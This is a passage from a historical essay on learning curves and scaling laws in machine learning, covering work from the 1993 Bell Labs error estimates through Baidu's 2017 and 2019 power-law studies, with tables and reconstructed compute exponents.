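A linear classifier had a training error of 28% and a test error of 32%, and the average of the two puts its irreducible error at about 30%. The lowest test error, 29%, came from a network with 5 hidden units. Larger networks did worse on the test set, but the average of their training and test errors fell until it leveled off at about 24% with 30 hidden units. For a different type of learning machine, which compares each example with stored prototypes, the average leveled off at 25%. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang concluded that noise in the records probably kept any learning machine's error from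 falling below about 25%, however much data it received.

The close agreement between two types of machine supports the estimate. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the training and test error curves were mirror images, so that the sum of the two errors stayed constant as the data set grew. The researchers could not check this because they trained each machine at only one training-set size.

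This work varied the size of the model but did not produce a power law. Cortes and Jackel's patent on the procedure, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, describes the irreducible error as falling roughly linearly with capacity until the machine is complex enough for the task. To find the point beyond which a larger machine no longer helps, they recommend doubling the capacity at each step and stopping when the estimate changes by no more than 5 to 10%.

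### Learning curves and the larger LeNets

The group also used learning curves to guide the design of its networks. LeCun and colleagues explain that they estimated the capacity of various machines from training and test errors at different training-set sizes. The estimates showed that the group needed machines with more capacity. This finding and an analysis of existing networks' mistakes led to LeNet 4 and LeNet 5.

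| Network | Adjustable parameters | Test error on the 60,000-digit data set |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | about 3,000 | 1.7% |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 | 60,000 | 0.9% |

These numbers do not establish a scaling law for model size, because the networks also differ in design and LeNet 5 trained on additional, artificially distorted digits. They also do not provide a second check of the 1993 forecast. Like the new network of 1993, LeNet 4 had more feature maps than LeNet 1, but it also had a larger input and an extra layer, and LeCun and colleagues do not say that the two are the same network.

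They did recognize that model size, data and compute had to grow together, though they expressed this relationship only in words. They observed that faster computers make larger networks feasible and that larger networks need larger training sets. Five years earlier, they wrote, a network as complex as LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and more data than they had.

A partial formula appeared three years later. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, cite the 1993 paper, together with two others, for an approximate rule about the gap between the two errors. If h is the effective capacity of the network, l the number of training examples and k a constant, the rule is

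test error − training error = k × (h/l)^α,

with α between 0.5 and 1. Doubling both the capacity and the data leaves the gap unchanged. Doubling the capacity alone makes it between 1.4 and 2 times as large.

This rule connects model size with data, but it covers only the gap between training and test error. To predict a larger network's test error, a researcher would also need to know how far its training error falls as capacity grows. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues say that training error falls, and that some intermediate capacity therefore gives the lowest test error, but they give no formula for the decline.

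"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) reports the test error of LeNet-5 after training on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits. These three measurements would have been enough to forecast the error on larger training sets with the 1993 method, but the paper concluded only that more data would improve accuracy. To test this, LeCun and his colleagues added 540,000 distorted copies of the original digits, and the test error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%.

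### Medical uses of the method

Outside Bell Labs, medical researchers took up the idea of extrapolating learning curves to decide how many samples to collect. In *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data* (2003), Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues cite the Bell Labs paper for "empirical scaling models called learning curves." They studied classifiers that use gene activity in a tissue sample to identify cancers or predict treatment outcomes. Tissue samples are expensive, so the researchers wanted to know whether collecting more would improve accuracy enough to justify the cost.

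They used the 1993 formula for test error but fitted it to test errors alone. They also added a rule to exclude training sets that were too small, keeping the measurement at each size only if the classifier did significantly better than others trained on randomly shuffled labels. For each size they used 50 random splits of the data, then fitted separate curves to the average, 25th percentile and 75th percentile of the error. The percentile curves gave a range around each forecast, which the Bell Labs method did not provide.

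Mukherjee and colleagues applied the procedure to eight cancer data sets and extrapolated the error to 400 training samples. In the five easier tasks, classifiers beat the shuffled versions with about 10 to 20 samples, which left enough larger sample sizes to fit a curve. The three tasks of predicting treatment outcomes needed about 40 to 60 samples to do so, and those data sets had only 50 to 70 in total. The researchers described the fitted curves for these three tasks as exploratory.

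Medical researchers later used power-law fits too. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (2012) fitted an inverse power law to the first few points of a learning curve and tested the predictions on 12 curves. In 2019, *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* used the same kind of fit for classifiers that detect blood diseases in scans of the lower spine. It estimated that reaching 85% accuracy would take more than 553 training samples.

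## Measurements on larger data sets from 1999 to 2017

After the Bell Labs work, researchers measured learning curves on much larger data sets: a billion words of text in 2001, about two trillion in 2007 and 300 million images in 2017. Many wanted to know whether more data would be worth the cost of collecting it. They found performance kept improving, but they disagreed about the shape of the curve.

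In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) trained C4.5, a standard program that classifies examples through a branching series of tests, on different amounts of data from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. They fitted a power law to each learning curve. They could then use the fitted curve to project the error for a larger training set, estimate how much data an acceptable error rate would require, and judge whether collecting more data would be worth the cost.

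Suppose a decision tree's error is 20% with 1,000 examples and falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.3. A second thousand examples would lower the error by 3.8 percentage points, and a third thousand by only 1.9. If every example costs the same, each point of improvement costs twice as much in the third batch as in the second. This work also showed that power-law learning curves occur in decision trees and are not limited to neural networks.

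### From a million words to two trillion

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of an effort to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before developing new algorithms, Banko and Brill tested how existing ones performed when trained on much more text. The algorithms had to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so the researchers had as many labeled examples as they wanted at no cost.

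For their first learning curve, they trained Winnow, the best method then known for the task, on up to a million words, as they describe in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. Accuracy rose quickly and then seemed to level off, which suggested that more text would bring only minor gains. But they had plotted the curve on a linear horizontal axis, where any curve with diminishing returns appears to flatten.

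Banko and Brill then collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained several learning methods on increasing portions of it. They tested each method on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line up to a billion words when plotted against corpus size on a logarithmic axis, and they called the curves "log-linear".

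The curves also crossed. The simplest method, which counts the words that appear next to each confusable word, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Cortes and colleagues had illustrated such a reversal with hypothetical curves, and these measurements showed a real one. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on a million.

Banko and Brill give exact figures for two pairs of words. As the training text grew from a million to a billion words, the error in choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% to 1.2%, and the error for "among" and "between" fell from 18% to 10%. If both errors followed power laws with no irreducible error, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09. Both are far below the 0.5 of the older theories and within the range that Baidu later measured. However, two measurements per pair are not enough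 to establish that the curves were power laws.

Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that Winnow still made after training on a billion words, to find out how much further the error could fall. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right choice, so more text would not help unless the method also used other clues. The last 1% were errors in the test text. By this rough count, about two-fifths of the remaining error was irreducible for that method.

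Banko and Brill also measured model size, which they again described as growing "log-linearly" with the amount of text. This time both axes of their plot were logarithmic, so the straight line represented a power law. Hestness and colleagues later estimated its exponent at about 0.72, so a thousandfold increase in text makes the model roughly 145 times larger. The models grew because more text contains more combinations of words to store, not because Banko and Brill chose larger sizes, so the measurements do not show how a larger or smaller model would have performed on the same text.

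Goodman (2001), also at Microsoft, came closer to varying model and data together in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*. The paper studied n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. A trigram model uses the two previous words. Goodman trained models on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 284 million words of business news and measured their cross-entropy loss in bits per word (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

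The value of each technique depended on the amount of text. Grouping similar words together lowered the loss by about 0.2 bits with 100,000 words but by only 0.1 bits with 284 million. Using separate models for different types of sentence helped more as the text grew, lowering the loss by 0.1 bits on the smallest data set and nearly 0.3 on the largest. Longer word sequences also became more useful. With 100,000 words, sequences longer than three words brought no improvement, while with 284 million, small gains continued up to seven words.

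These results show that the best model becomes more complex as data grows. Goodman measured the loss for sequence lengths from 1 to 10, and also 20, at all four data sizes. The purpose was to compare techniques, and Goodman did not use the measurements to derive a formula for predicting the loss of a larger model on more text.

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as much text as Goodman's largest data set. They used the models to improve automatic translation. Statistical translation systems of the time combined a translation model, which estimated how well a sentence matched the original, with a language model, which estimated how likely the sentence was in the target language. Unlike the translation model, which needed texts in both languages, the language model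 needed text only in the target language, so it could be trained on ordinary web pages.

The largest models contained 300 billion word sequences. At this scale, the usual methods of assigning probabilities to unseen sequences required a lot of computation, so Brants and colleagues introduced one that required less, "Stupid Backoff". They explain how it works in a patent application with the same title as their paper. If a sequence appears in the training text, the model uses its relative frequency. If not, the model drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty. The resulting scores do not add up to 1 as probabilities must, so they do not give a valid cross-entropy loss.

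Researchers could still judge such a model by the translations it helped to produce. The standard measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. Later tests of statistical translation systems found a roughly logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the training data gave about the same gain. The gains were smaller when the data came from a different subject area.

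By 2008, the benefit of large language models for translation was no longer controversial. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, thought this benefit should surprise nobody. Their system also gained more than two BLEU points from an early neural language model, so using more text was not the only way to improve translation.

### Three hundred million images

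For years, the largest standard training set for image recognition hardly grew, even as networks became much deeper and processors much faster. Researchers were still using about a million images from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked what would happen with 10 or 100 times as much data.

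Sun and colleagues used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. They first trained a 101-layer network to predict these labels, then trained it further on other tasks, such as object detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a photograph. They scored object detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

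To measure the effect of data size, they repeated the first stage of training on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of data size, especially when they kept most of the network fixed during the second stage. They found the same pattern when the network labeled every pixel of an image, and concluded that performance "increases logarithmically" with the amount of training data.

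However, the slope of the reported curve reflects training time as well as the amount of data, because Sun and colleagues compared the networks after four passes through each subset. The network with 10 million images had only one-thirtieth as much training as the network with 300 million. Longer training might have helped the networks with less data. On the full collection, the detection score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. A network trained on the much smaller ImageNet improved from 27.4 after 12 passes to 34.5 after 150.

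Sun and colleagues could do little to correct this, because four passes through all 300 million images took two months on 50 processors. They also warned that their results probably underestimated the benefit of data at every size, because they had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images.

The benefit of more data also depended on model size. An earlier study of 100 million photographs had found that detection performance stopped improving, which Sun and colleagues attributed partly to its smaller networks. They tested networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the detection score by 1.87 points for the 50-layer network and by 3 points for the 152-layer one. But they did not vary the depth on the subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, so they did not measure how the best depth changes as a collection grows.

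### Logarithmic curves and power laws

A logarithmic curve has the form

accuracy = a + c × log₁₀(x),

where x is the amount of data and c is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Under a power law, each tenfold increase instead removes the same percentage of the reducible error, so the number of points it adds keeps shrinking.

Over a limited range, the two curves can look almost identical. In the invented example below, both have an error of 30% with a million examples and 20% with 100 million. The power law has an exponent of 0.088 and no irreducible error.

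| Training examples | Error on the logarithmic curve | Error on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| 10 million | 25% | 24.5% |
| 100 million | 20% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 15% | 16.3% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 13.3% |
| 100 billion | 5% | 10.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0% | 8.9% |

Between 1 million and 100 million examples, the curves are never much more than half a percentage point apart, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. They separate beyond that range, and reaching an error of 10% takes 10 billion examples according to the logarithmic curve but about 260 billion according to the power law. The logarithmic curve cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts an error below zero past a trillion examples.

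The reason for the resemblance is mathematical. If x is the amount of data as a multiple of the smallest data set, then

x^(−α) = 1 − α ln x + (α ln x)²/2 − …

The first two terms form a logarithmic curve. In the example, the third term is only 0.08 after a hundredfold increase in data but 0.74 after a millionfold increase. The smaller the exponent, the longer the two curves stay close.

Researchers have interpreted similar results differently. Hestness and colleagues thought that Banko and Brill's "log-linear" results looked like a power law, as did those of Baidu's speech system Deep Speech 2. They found it curious that Sun and colleagues had instead concluded that accuracy grows logarithmically.

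The image data could not distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law. Sun and colleagues report detection scores of 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. If the score kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, it would reach 41.7 with 3 billion images. If the gap between the score and 100 instead followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.03, the score would reach 41.3, only 0.4 points lower.

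Google later assembled a collection of nearly 3 billion images, but it did not provide a clean test of either curve. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that networks trained on the larger collection did better even before they had seen as many images as the old one contained. Up to that point, networks trained on either collection have seen the same number of different images, so the improvement must come from the images or their labels rather than their number.

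Later papers continued to use the logarithmic description. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) applies it to the results of Sun and colleagues and of a 2018 study of Instagram images, and *How much data do you need?* (2024) repeats it. The 2024 paper also discusses a more flexible S-shaped formula that includes the power law as a special case. This formula gives the same result as the power law when all the measurements lie in the power-law region, and its extra flexibility helps when some lie outside it.

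### Deciding whether to collect more data

Banko and Brill recommended building larger labeled collections and putting less emphasis on comparisons of algorithms that used only small ones. If accuracy was still rising at a billion words, they reasoned, researchers who compared algorithms on a million were perhaps putting their resources into the wrong thing.

Most language tasks do not come with free labels, so Banko and Brill estimated the cost of adding grammatical labels to a billion words. If software labeled the words with 95% accuracy and people checked every label, the work would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. If software could also find exactly which labels were wrong, the cost would fall to $2 million, or to $200,000 if each correction fixed ten similar errors. But they could not say how much the labeled data would improve accuracy, because their learning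 curves were for a different task.

They also tried to avoid the cost by having a group of trained classifiers label new text automatically. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as they added 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With correct labels on the full billion words, it reached 98.8%. The learning curve for correctly labeled text did not apply to text the classifiers had labeled.

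Sun and colleagues wanted to persuade their field to build larger image collections. Like Banko and Brill, they described the shape of their curves but published no fitted formula, so they gave no numerical forecast to test with a larger training run. Unlike the Bell Labs group with its 60,000 digits, none of the large text and image studies made a prediction and then tested it at a larger scale.

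None of them worked out how to divide a fixed budget between model size and data, either. Goodman recognized the related problem that the most accurate language models were far too large for practical use, but set memory limits aside to build the best possible model. Goodman left the search for the best model of a given size mostly to future research, calling it more interesting and much more complicated.

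## Baidu's measurements of 2017

Most studies before 2017 measured learning curves for a single kind of task. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues, a team of nine at Baidu, published curves for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They used the same procedure for all four and measured how large a network each amount of data required. The work grew out of speech recognition research at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, where researchers had noticed the effect of scale a few years earlier.

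### Speech recognition and the first curves

In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a network that converts English or Mandarin speech directly into text. To find out how much more data would help, they trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of their English recordings and measured the share of words it got wrong on ordinary and on noisy speech.

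| Hours of training speech | Word error, ordinary speech | Word error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues concluded that the error falls as a power law, by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That figure fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the step from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error by more than half. The points therefore bend on logarithmic axes, as one would expect from a network of fixed size approaching its irreducible error. A power law with an exponent of 0.46 plus a constant of 5.6 percentage points comes within 0.1 points of all five measurements on ordinary speech, but the Deep Speech 2 team did not fit such a constant.

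In a separate experiment, the Baidu researchers kept the data fixed and enlarged the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, which lowered the error on ordinary speech from 10.6% to 7.8%. They expected larger data sets to need larger networks, but they did not vary data and network size together.

Dario Amodei, whose name comes first on the paper because the list is alphabetical, later co-wrote the OpenAI paper of 2020. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he recalled joining Baidu in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI and trying larger speech networks, more data and longer training. Performance kept improving, but he said, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days." He first thought the effect might be a quirk of speech recognition. His recollection suggests that people at the laboratory had informally noticed the benefits of scale about three years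 before they published a systematic study.

Gregory Diamos, who worked on both Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study, gives a different account of how the study began. In the 2024 Nutanix podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, he credits Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the laboratory. Diamos says Engel varied all the settings of the speech system, and one of the plots showed a simple relationship between accuracy, data and model size. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers, who spent about a year testing the relationship on other tasks and found no task where it failed. Deep Speech 2 lists Engel as an author, but the 2017 paper does not. Diamos was speaking from memory and misdated the 2017 paper to 2016, so the details may not be exact.

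### Finding the best network for each amount of data

The Bell Labs researchers had drawn a separate curve for each fixed network. Hestness and colleagues wanted the curve that a team would follow if it enlarged its network as its data grew. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Choose a network design that is among the best for the task, and reproduce its published result on the full data set.
2. Shuffle the data and cut it into subsets, called shards, each about twice as large as the one before. The largest is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest.
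3. Set aside one collection of examples for measuring the error of every network, whatever shard it trained on.
4. Train many versions of the network on the smallest shard, with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest error.
5. For the next shard, enlarge that network and search among similar sizes for the new best one. Repeat up to the largest shard.

They also removed regularization, techniques such as weight decay that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely, because it reduces a network's effective capacity and they wanted to know how much capacity each shard needed. The exception was translation, where they kept dropout, which switches off random units during training, although they found similar exponents without it.

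In most cases they also retuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and the batch size (the number of examples per adjustment), which took a lot of computation. The whole study would have taken a single graphics processor about 50 years, and the longest training runs lasted six weeks.

### Fixed networks and growing networks

In the translation experiments, the shape of the learning curve depended heavily on whether the network could grow with the dataset. Hestness and colleagues first trained two German-to-English networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard of the training data. A power law plus a constant fit each curve to within 0.6%, with exponents of 0.36 for the smaller network and 0.30 for the larger. They then built a composite curve from the best network at each data size. This curve stayed in the power-law region for longer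 but was flatter, with a projected exponent of about 0.128.

The composite exponent looks smaller partly because the formulas differ. The fixed-network exponents describe how fast the error approaches a constant, while the composite exponent describes the total error, with no constant subtracted.

Fixing the model's size had the same effect in speech recognition. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million stayed close to the composite curve up to much larger data sets.

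### The exponents

The composite curves had the following exponents.

| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent | Drop in error when data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Recurrent, with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% |
| Language modeling, words | Recurrent (two designs) | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 5% |
| Language modeling, characters | Recurrent | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 6% |
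| Image classification | Convolutional | Wrong first choice | 0.309 | 19% |
| Speech recognition | Recurrent (two designs) | Wrong characters | about 0.30 | 19% |

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. A convolutional network checks for the same small patterns all over an image.

All the exponents in the table are smaller than the 0.5 or 1 predicted by older theories. Hestness and colleagues had tried to match the theoretical assumptions in their first translation tests and still found smaller exponents. They proved that a very simple learner, which estimates the bias of a coin by counting heads, has an exponent of 0.5. They suspected that the structure of real data made the measured exponents smaller, but had no theory that predicted the exponent for a given task.

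In an announcement republished by ETF Trends, Baidu's researchers presented as a main result that networks learn from real data more slowly than theory suggests. A word-level language model with an exponent of 0.066 needs about 36,000 times as much data to halve its loss, compared with four times as much under a theoretical exponent of 0.5.

The exponent depends on the measure of error as well as the task. For the same image networks, it was 0.309 for the share of images where the network's first guess was wrong, 0.350 for cross-entropy loss, and 0.488 for the share where all five of its best guesses were wrong. The last is close to the theoretical 0.5 and outside the range of 0.07 to 0.35 that the researchers give as usual, so the range partly reflects their choice of measures.

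The exponents also depend on the assumption that the irreducible error is zero, which is doubtful for language. Suppose 1 nat of a word model's loss is irreducible. At a loss of 3.37 nats, the slope Baidu measured would then correspond to an exponent of about 0.094 for the reducible part, instead of 0.066.

### Where the power law begins and ends

The region in which a network has too little data to learn was clearest in image classification. The data set had 1,000 categories, so a network that guessed at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than chance. Their error began to follow a power law only above this point.

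Hestness and colleagues found that poor training settings could also keep a network's error near the level of random guessing, even when the network had enough data to be in the power-law region. A researcher looking only at the error could not tell whether it needed more data or better settings.

The researchers attributed the irreducible error, the level at which the curve flattens, to randomness in the data, mislabeled examples and other causes of imperfect learning. They observed this flattening in toy problems but not on any real task, so their evidence supports the middle of the curve much better than its end.

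The Baidu researchers suggested using human performance to judge how much a network can still improve. If people given the same information make fewer mistakes than the network, the network has probably not reached the irreducible error.

### Models grew more slowly than data

The search for the best network at each data size produced a second power law:

best model size ∝ D^p,

where D is the amount of data and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent p was about 0.57 for image networks and 0.69 for the two word models with the best scaling. It was 0.78 for a deeper word model, and between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models. All of these values are below 1, so the best model grew more slowly than its data. With an exponent of 0.69, ten times as much text requires a model about five times as large.

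Hestness and colleagues argued that the exponent should normally lie between 0.5 and 1. For the upper limit, they reasoned that if a model had to grow as fast as its data, one could store the data instead of training a model. They based the lower limit on theoretical results about how much a network with a given number of parameters can represent.

In 2017, Baidu's researchers tested too few model sizes in speech recognition to give a reliable exponent for how the best model size grows with the amount of data. In the other domains, the growth was regular enough that they considered the best model size for a larger data set predictable. Unlike Banko and Brill, they compared different model sizes on the same data. This was the main advance over earlier learning-curve studies, because it connected model size to data with a numerical rule.

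### Better designs lowered the curve but did not steepen it

The most surprising finding, according to the second part of the announcement in ETF Trends, was that different networks for the same task had the same exponent. Increasing a word model's depth from two to four layers raised its loss by about 1.5% at every data size but did not change the slope. A different recurrent design had nearly the same slope. The two speech networks produced text by different mechanisms, yet their exponents were 0.299 and 0.296.

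The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, made little difference to the slope either. For character models, stochastic gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.0936 and the newer Adam method gave 0.0954. Adam's loss was about 5% lower at each data size. With exponents this small, stochastic gradient descent would need about 1.7 times as much data to match it.

If this pattern held generally, learning curves for the same task would never cross, and researchers could save compute by comparing designs on small data sets. Hestness and colleagues recommended doing so, as long as the data set was large enough to be in the power-law region. They admitted that they had no method for deciding how large that was. Their recommendation conflicts with Banko and Brill's results, in which learning curves crossed. The two results are compatible if only sufficiently similar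 methods share a slope.

The evidence for a shared slope is narrow. The researchers compared two recurrent designs for words, two networks for speech and two optimizers for characters. They tested only one family of networks for images and one for translation. They found nothing that changed the exponent, but they didn't rule out that something could. They suggested studying ways to select and augment training data, since a steeper curve would mean that the network learns more from each additional example.

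### The compute law implied by the results

Hestness and colleagues did not publish a power law for compute. It is possible to reconstruct one from their two measured laws, assuming that every network makes the same number of passes over its data. For word models, the steps are:

1. Loss falls as D^−0.066.
2. The best model size, N, grows as D^0.69.
3. Compute, C, is proportional to N × D, so it grows as D^0.69 × D = D^1.69.
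4. Turned around, D grows as C^(1/1.69). Loss therefore falls as C^(−0.066/1.69), or about C^−0.039.

A tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 9%. Kaplan and colleagues later reported a compute exponent of 0.050, which is fairly close, although they used different networks and text.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) gives the missing model-size exponents for translation (0.68) and speech (0.54), so the same calculation can be done for all the tasks.

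| Task | Implied compute exponent | Increase in compute that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, words | 0.039 | about 50 million times |
| Language modeling, characters | 0.053 | about 500,000 times |
| Translation | 0.076 | about 9,000 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.19 | about 36 times |
| Image classification | 0.20 | about 34 times |

The 2019 paper also supports the third step of the reconstruction. Hestness and colleagues found that the number of operations their networks used per training example grew in proportion to the number of parameters. For character models they measured 900 operations per parameter on sequences of 150 characters, which is six per parameter per character, the same factor that Kaplan and colleagues use.

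The assumption about passes is harder to check. The 2017 study used the version of each network with the lowest validation error, which may have come after a different number of passes on each shard. If training took fewer passes as the data grew, compute would have grown more slowly than D^1.69 and the implied exponent would be higher. For example, if the number of passes fell as D^−0.2, the exponent for word models would be 0.044.

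The reconstruction also implies that model size would grow as C^0.41 and data as C^0.59, so with ten times the compute, a team would use a model 2.6 times as large and 3.9 times as much data. This allocation isn't compute-optimal, because for each data set the Baidu team chose the network with the lowest error, regardless of how much compute it took to train. A somewhat smaller network might have been almost as good with half the compute, and the rest could have been used to train on more data. The reconstructed curve therefore gives a loss that is achievable with a given amount of compute, but a better split between model size and data might give a lower one.

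For the character models, Adam was the better choice if data was scarce, but stochastic gradient descent needed less compute to reach the same loss. On the same data, Adam achieved a 5% lower loss, but its best networks had 8 to 11 times as many parameters. A team with plenty of text could match that loss by using stochastic gradient descent with 1.7 times the data and a correspondingly larger network. By the same reconstruction, that would take about 2.6 times the original compute, compared with 8 to 11 times for Adam.

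### Predictions about compute and hardware

Hestness and colleagues recognized that their results could lead to a compute law, although they did not fit one. They wrote that the curves for error and model size "may offer a way to project the compute requirements" of a given accuracy. A company could then decide how much computing capacity to build, and chip designers could anticipate their customers' needs. The researchers expected each faster generation of hardware to improve accuracy by a predictable amount, larger in some applications than in others.

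Based on the implied exponents, doubling the compute would lower an image classifier's error by about 13% but a word model's loss by less than 3%.

The Baidu researchers also considered techniques that make training faster but less accurate, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. They thought an accuracy loss of up to 20% might be easy to recover if the extra speed allowed larger networks and more data. That depends on the task. According to the reconstruction, reversing a 20% increase in error would take about 2.5 times the compute in image classification but over 100 times in word modeling, and few techniques could speed up training that much.

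### Weaknesses in the evidence

The networks for language, translation and speech were all recurrent, so Baidu's results did not show whether the exponents would carry over to transformers, the type of network that Kaplan and colleagues would later study.

The measurements also drifted above the power law on the largest shards. Word models began to depart from it at 10% of the full data set, and character models at 2%. The Baidu team attributed the drift to larger networks being harder to train and to networks running out of capacity. Raising the batch size and learning rate closed much of the gap, and the best word models were then on the power law or just above it.

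This supports their explanation, but their test favors the power law because they treated a departure from the line as a reason to search harder for better settings. Some of the remaining gap could have been the start of a real flattening. The researchers could not check this with much larger runs because they often ran out of processor memory when training the largest networks on the largest shards.

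The word "predictable" in the paper's title refers mainly to how well smooth curves describe the measurements. The team used the best model size on one shard to estimate the best size for the next, but each step only doubled the data. They did not report fitting the error curve to small shards, forecasting the error on a much larger one, and then checking the forecast. The 1993 Bell Labs forecast, despite its tiny scale, is better evidence that error can be predicted this way.

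Finally, the study contains no formula for the error as a function of both model size and the amount of data. Its two laws describe only the best model for each data set, so they don't give the error of a model that is, for example, ten times too small.

### Reception in 2017 and 2018

Early readers saw the paper mainly as a guide to planning. In *Why Uber is betting on evolution*, an issue of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2017) described the results as rules of thumb and the beginnings of a theory of deep learning. He thought the insight was useful but still needed experimental validation. He also took it as a sign that compute would become as strategically important to AI as data.

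Adrian Colyer's March 2018 review of Hestness and colleagues, on a blog about computer science research, focused mainly on data and business strategy. Colyer thought the findings might change some companies' strategies, because the companies could now estimate the return on collecting more data. The review advised finding a model that suits the problem on a small data set before scaling it up. It originally described more data as putting a model on an "exponential path of improvement," but Colyer corrected the sentence after a reader objected that a power law brings diminishing returns.

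The Baidu researchers also promoted the work to engineers. Hestness (2018) spoke about the laboratory's research in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, a talk at an AI conference in San Francisco that September.

### The cost of passing human-level accuracy

In their 2019 paper, Hestness and colleagues set accuracy targets by asking experts what they would like to reach and consulting earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. They then used the 2017 learning curves to estimate how much data each target would require, how large the model would have to be, and how long one pass over the data would take on a single processor similar to Nvidia's V100.

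| Task | Best error at the time | Target | More data | Larger model | One pass on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Language modeling, characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
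| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

For word models, the target loss is 26% below the best loss at the time. With an exponent of 0.066, reaching it takes about 100 times as much text. The best model size grows as the 0.68 power of the data, so the model has to be 23 times as large, with 23.8 billion parameters. Compute is proportional to both data and model size, so it rises about 2,300 times.

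When an exponent is small, a slight error in it changes the forecast a lot. If the exponent for word language models were 0.060 instead of 0.066, reaching the same target would take about 170 times as much text instead of 100 times. The speech forecast doesn't match its published inputs, since an exponent of 0.291 and a target of 4% give about 20 times more data, not 33.

A more basic problem is that the forecasts use a power law with no irreducible error, while the targets for language are close to estimates of the lowest loss that any model of English could reach. The formula is least reliable near that limit, because the curve should be flattening. If 1 nat of the word model's loss were irreducible, reaching the target would take about 150 times as much text, and if all of the target loss were irreducible, no amount of text would be enough.

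Hestness and colleagues then planned how to train the word model in a reasonable time. A more efficient version of the network would reduce the ideal time for one pass through the data to 2,707 days on one processor. They estimated that a team could complete a pass in about a week by spreading both the data and the network over 2,048 processors, although the processors would use only 14.5% of their capacity for useful calculation.

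Baidu's researchers also found that language models would need 8 to 100 times more memory than a single processor had, so they urged chip designers to add memory instead of concentrating on speed. This advice was for recurrent networks, which must process a sequence one step at a time. Language researchers were already moving to transformers, which process all positions in a training text in parallel and make better use of fast processors.

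## The 2019 formula that joined data and model size

Baidu's laws covered only the best network for each amount of data. In September 2019, four researchers based mainly at MIT published a formula that covers every combination of network size and data. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) asked how much data and how large a network a team needs to reach a given error, and whether the team could work this out from small experiments.

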